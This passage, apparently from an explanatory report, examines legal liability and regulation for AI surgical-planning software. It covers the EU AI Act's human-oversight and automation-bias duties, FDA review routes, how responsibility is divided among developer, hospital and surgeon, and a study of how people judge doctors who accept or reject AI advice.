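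Twelve of the 43 recalled devices had recorded problems with how people used them, slightly more than had any other specific kind of problem. This category includes failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected. That matters for liability because a manufacturer could classify planning from the wrong kind of scan as a user's mistake, even if clearer instructions or an input check would have prevented it. Medtronic, for example, told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents with its heart monitors.

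Neither study gives a recall rate for surgical planning software. A low rate would not prove such software safe, because a company can recall a product only after somebody has noticed the fault.

### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). It also names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time a rule of EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

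The Act gives separate duties to the provider, usually the company that develops the software, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it.

| Who | Duty | Applies to medical devices from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider | Enable those people to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |
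| Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence (Article 26) | 2 August 2028 |
| Both | Take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Already applies |

The 2028 date applies to AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* notes that manufacturers gained an extra 12 months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the extension to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, covering quality management, was available, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

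Even after August 2028, many hospitals may use software that never had to meet Article 14. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore buy a knee-planning program in 2027 and still use it in 2030 without the Act's oversight duties applying.

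The July amendment could also narrow the oversight duty. The new wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where medical-device law gives equal or better protection. This could reduce the developer's duty under Article 14 but not the hospital's under Article 26. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

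The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system intended only to assist the user or improve efficiency no longer counts as one, even if it is part of a regulated product. This should make little difference to planning software that is a medical device in its own right, but it could matter for a planning feature built into a surgical robot if the manufacturer describes the feature as a convenience.

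Medical-device law may also change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to a second Mondaq article, the proposal would move some software to a lower risk class and was before the Parliament and Council in mid-2026. If planning software moved to a class that doesn't require assessment by a notified body, the AI Act's high-risk rules might no longer apply to it.

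### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The developer has to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the hospital and depends partly on the person and the organisation. For example, a developer can choose how a plan looks on the screen but cannot decide how many plans a surgeon must approve before the first operation of the day.

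Awareness may also do little to prevent the bias, since the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors even after 20 hours of AI training. A developer might satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a warning in the manual, but the broader duty to make oversight effective might require more.

Enforcement is also difficult, because to prove that a surgeon relied too much on AI, an authority has to know what the right decision was. That is possible for a missing artery, but much harder for a matter of preference such as leg alignment. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, to give developers more specific guidance than a general duty of awareness.

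Whether an injured patient receives compensation depends on national negligence law and product liability law, not on the AI Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so a patient can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

### How US law treats software that reads scans

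In the United States, the FDA regulates image-based planning software even when a surgeon approves the plan. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. But the exemption does not cover software intended to process or analyse medical images, so a program that plans a knee replacement from a CT scan is a medical device.

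A program that reads only the radiologist's written report might qualify for the exemption. The surgeon could then review the reasoning in the text but could not tell from it whether the original images were good enough.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), outlines how the FDA approaches AI devices. In 2019 the agency proposed a framework that ranks software by how strongly its output affects a decision and how serious the patient's condition is, with closer review for higher-risk software. A developer can also submit a plan for future changes, then update the software within that plan without a new application each time. This lets developers fix faults quickly, but a surgeon who has learned where one version tends to go wrong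 may not know the weaknesses of the next.

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares its product with one already authorised. The older product may contain no AI. Lee and colleagues note that this route does not require prospective testing on people. A company can therefore sell planning software without having measured how often surgeons catch its errors.

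Public records also contain little information about the images a program needs. Ren and colleagues found a statement of conformity with the DICOM file format for 559 of the 903 devices. Since 692 of the devices were for radiology, at least 133 radiology devices had no such statement. A statement means only that the software handles the format correctly, so a hospital still needs to know whether the developer tested the software on 5 mm slices or images made with a sharp kernel.

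The FDA has also lost some of the staff who examine these questions. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The Department of Health and Human Services says the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product.

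### Developer, hospital and surgeon

The SAGES white paper is professional guidance and does not bind courts, but it usefully describes how responsibility might be divided. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a developer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or failing to warn users about a known limit. A hospital can be liable if it adopts unsuitable software, neglects updates or fails to monitor the software's performance. A surgeon can be liable for following advice that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong.

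The table applies these principles to faults described earlier. The examples are illustrations, and courts have not tested them.

| Fault | Who could have prevented harm | Possible basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The 3D model lacks an artery that is clear on the scan | Surgeon and developer | Inadequate checking; defective software |
| Radiology sends a sharp-kernel scan, against the instructions | Hospital | Careless use of the software |
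| The developer knows that sharp kernels cause errors but does not say so | Developer | Failure to warn |
| An update makes implant sizes less accurate for months | Developer and hospital | Inadequate testing; failure to monitor |
| The surgeon uses the program on patients it was not designed for | Surgeon, and perhaps developer | Misuse; missing safeguards in the software |

Contracts can change who ends up paying. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that companies may include disclaimers or require hospitals to cover the companies' legal costs. A hospital that signs such a contract could pay for a defect it had no way to find.

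The white paper recommends that every hospital have a committee to review AI systems, audit them regularly and respond to incidents. It also suggests certifying surgeons to use particular AI tools, with training on each tool's known failures. This would be more useful for approving plans than a general course on AI, because a surgeon who knows that a program often misses small veins can look for them. The software should also block clearly unsuitable uses, for example by rejecting the wrong kind of scan.

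Surgeons would also have to explain the AI's role to the patient, including the risk of error and how they will check its output. According to the white paper, surgeons are not automatically liable for an unavoidable complication that they explained beforehand, but they can be liable if they fail to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. A consent form that mentions software errors would therefore be a poor defence for a surgeon who never opened the scan.

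### How people judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, September 2026) is a randomised study of how people might judge such cases. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults. The researchers chose these groups because lay jurors often decide malpractice cases in the United States, whereas German courts give great weight to independent medical experts.

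Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

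The paper compares doctors who accepted the advice with doctors who rejected it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives non-standard treatment, so that comparison mixes the effect of rejecting the advice with the effect of the treatment. The table instead groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received. The paper misprints one of the German physicians' ratings as 60.07, which the table corrects to 6.07.

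| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard (rejected) | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard (accepted) | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

US adults rated the same treatment 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the patient received. Among German physicians, the AI's recommendation made a significant difference of 0.76 points for the non-standard dose, but the difference for the standard dose could have been due to chance. Among German adults, only the difference for the standard dose was significant.

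When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice received similar ratings. For US adults, the benefit of providing standard care seems to have roughly cancelled out the loss of the AI's support when a doctor rejected the advice. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings statistically equivalent, but the German physicians' results allow for an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the advice. That is nearly as large as the 0.72-point penalty these physicians gave for rejecting standard advice.

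The study was much simpler than a trial, since participants heard no competing experts and did not deliberate with others. The researchers also excluded about 43% of participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. The story left out whether the doctor had checked the AI's reasoning, and a juror might judge a surgeon who compared the plan with the scan very differently from one who approved it in ten seconds.

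### Does liability reward following the machine?

The experiment suggests that it can, especially when the AI recommends something ordinary. That is a concern for surgical planning because a plan that has the wrong implant size or omits an artery can look ordinary. A surgeon who suspects such an error would have to depart from what appears to be standard care.

A surgeon's legal risk depends on how often patients come to harm and how often a court would then find the surgeon liable:

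legal risk = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

In an invented example, surgeons harm 20 of every 1,000 patients when they follow a certain kind of plan and 15 of every 1,000 when they overrule it. If courts found them liable in 20% of the first set of cases and 30% of the second, they would be liable 4 times per 1,000 patients for following the plan and 4.5 times for overruling it. Following the plan would be legally safer for the surgeons, even though it would harm five more patients. The experiment measured opinions of a doctor's decision, which do not convert directly into chances of liability.

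Surgeons may also have to explain themselves more often when they disagree with the software. In *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, a review of legal questions in orthopaedics, Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026) found no relevant court decisions, but they expect that surgeons may have to justify departing from a recommendation without fully understanding how the software reached it. If hospitals store AI advice in the patient's record, a lawyer can later point to advice the surgeon ignored. Basile and colleagues think better-validated software would make departures even harder to justify.

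Existing law also discourages blind agreement. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information independently. The surgeon can therefore face criticism for following a bad plan or for rejecting a good one. Recording a specific reason would help the surgeon defend either decision. For example, a change to the plan would be easier to defend with the note "the landmark lies on a metal streak" than with a note that the plan felt wrong.

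Similarly, detailed logs could protect a surgeon who examined the scan carefully but become evidence against one who spent 20 seconds on a straightforward case. Some surgeons may resist logging for this reason, even where it would help the hospital find faults.

### When the surgeon cannot see the fault

Making the surgeon solely responsible has some advantages. The patient knows whom to hold to account, and the surgeon has a strong reason to check the plan. The surgeon is also the last person who can stop the operation, and has usually examined the patient. Hashimoto and colleagues cite interviews in which surgeons generally accepted that final responsibility was theirs.

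But checking can prevent only errors that the surgeon can find. A surgeon can trace an artery on a scan, but cannot inspect the images used to train the model. The reconstruction kernel is an intermediate case. The image file may name the kernel, but few surgeons would know which kernels are suitable for the software unless the developer told them. The hospital controls the scanner's presets, and the developer can test the software with different kernels, so they can prevent the use of an unsuitable kernel much more easily than the surgeon can.

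Holding the surgeon solely responsible could also leave the patient without compensation. In a negligence case, the court asks whether a reasonably competent surgeon would have noticed the fault. If trained reviewers usually miss errors of that kind, as some of the radiotherapy tests suggest, the surgeon may have met the standard of care. The patient would then lose the claim and have no one else to sue. The developer would also have less reason to fix the fault.

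It would be fairer for each party to answer for what it could reasonably have known and controlled. The surgeon would still have to compare the plan with the scan, follow the instructions and refuse software whose limits the developer will not disclose. The hospital would answer for the scan settings and for giving surgeons enough time to check. The developer would answer for errors in the model and for failing to state which images it had tested the model on.

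Dividing responsibility in this way burdens patients, who may have to work out which party caused the harm. To do this, they need the original images and their settings, the software version, the plan as first proposed and every change the surgeon made. If the hospital has kept only the approved plan, a patient may be unable to prove whether the error came from the scan, the software or the surgeon.
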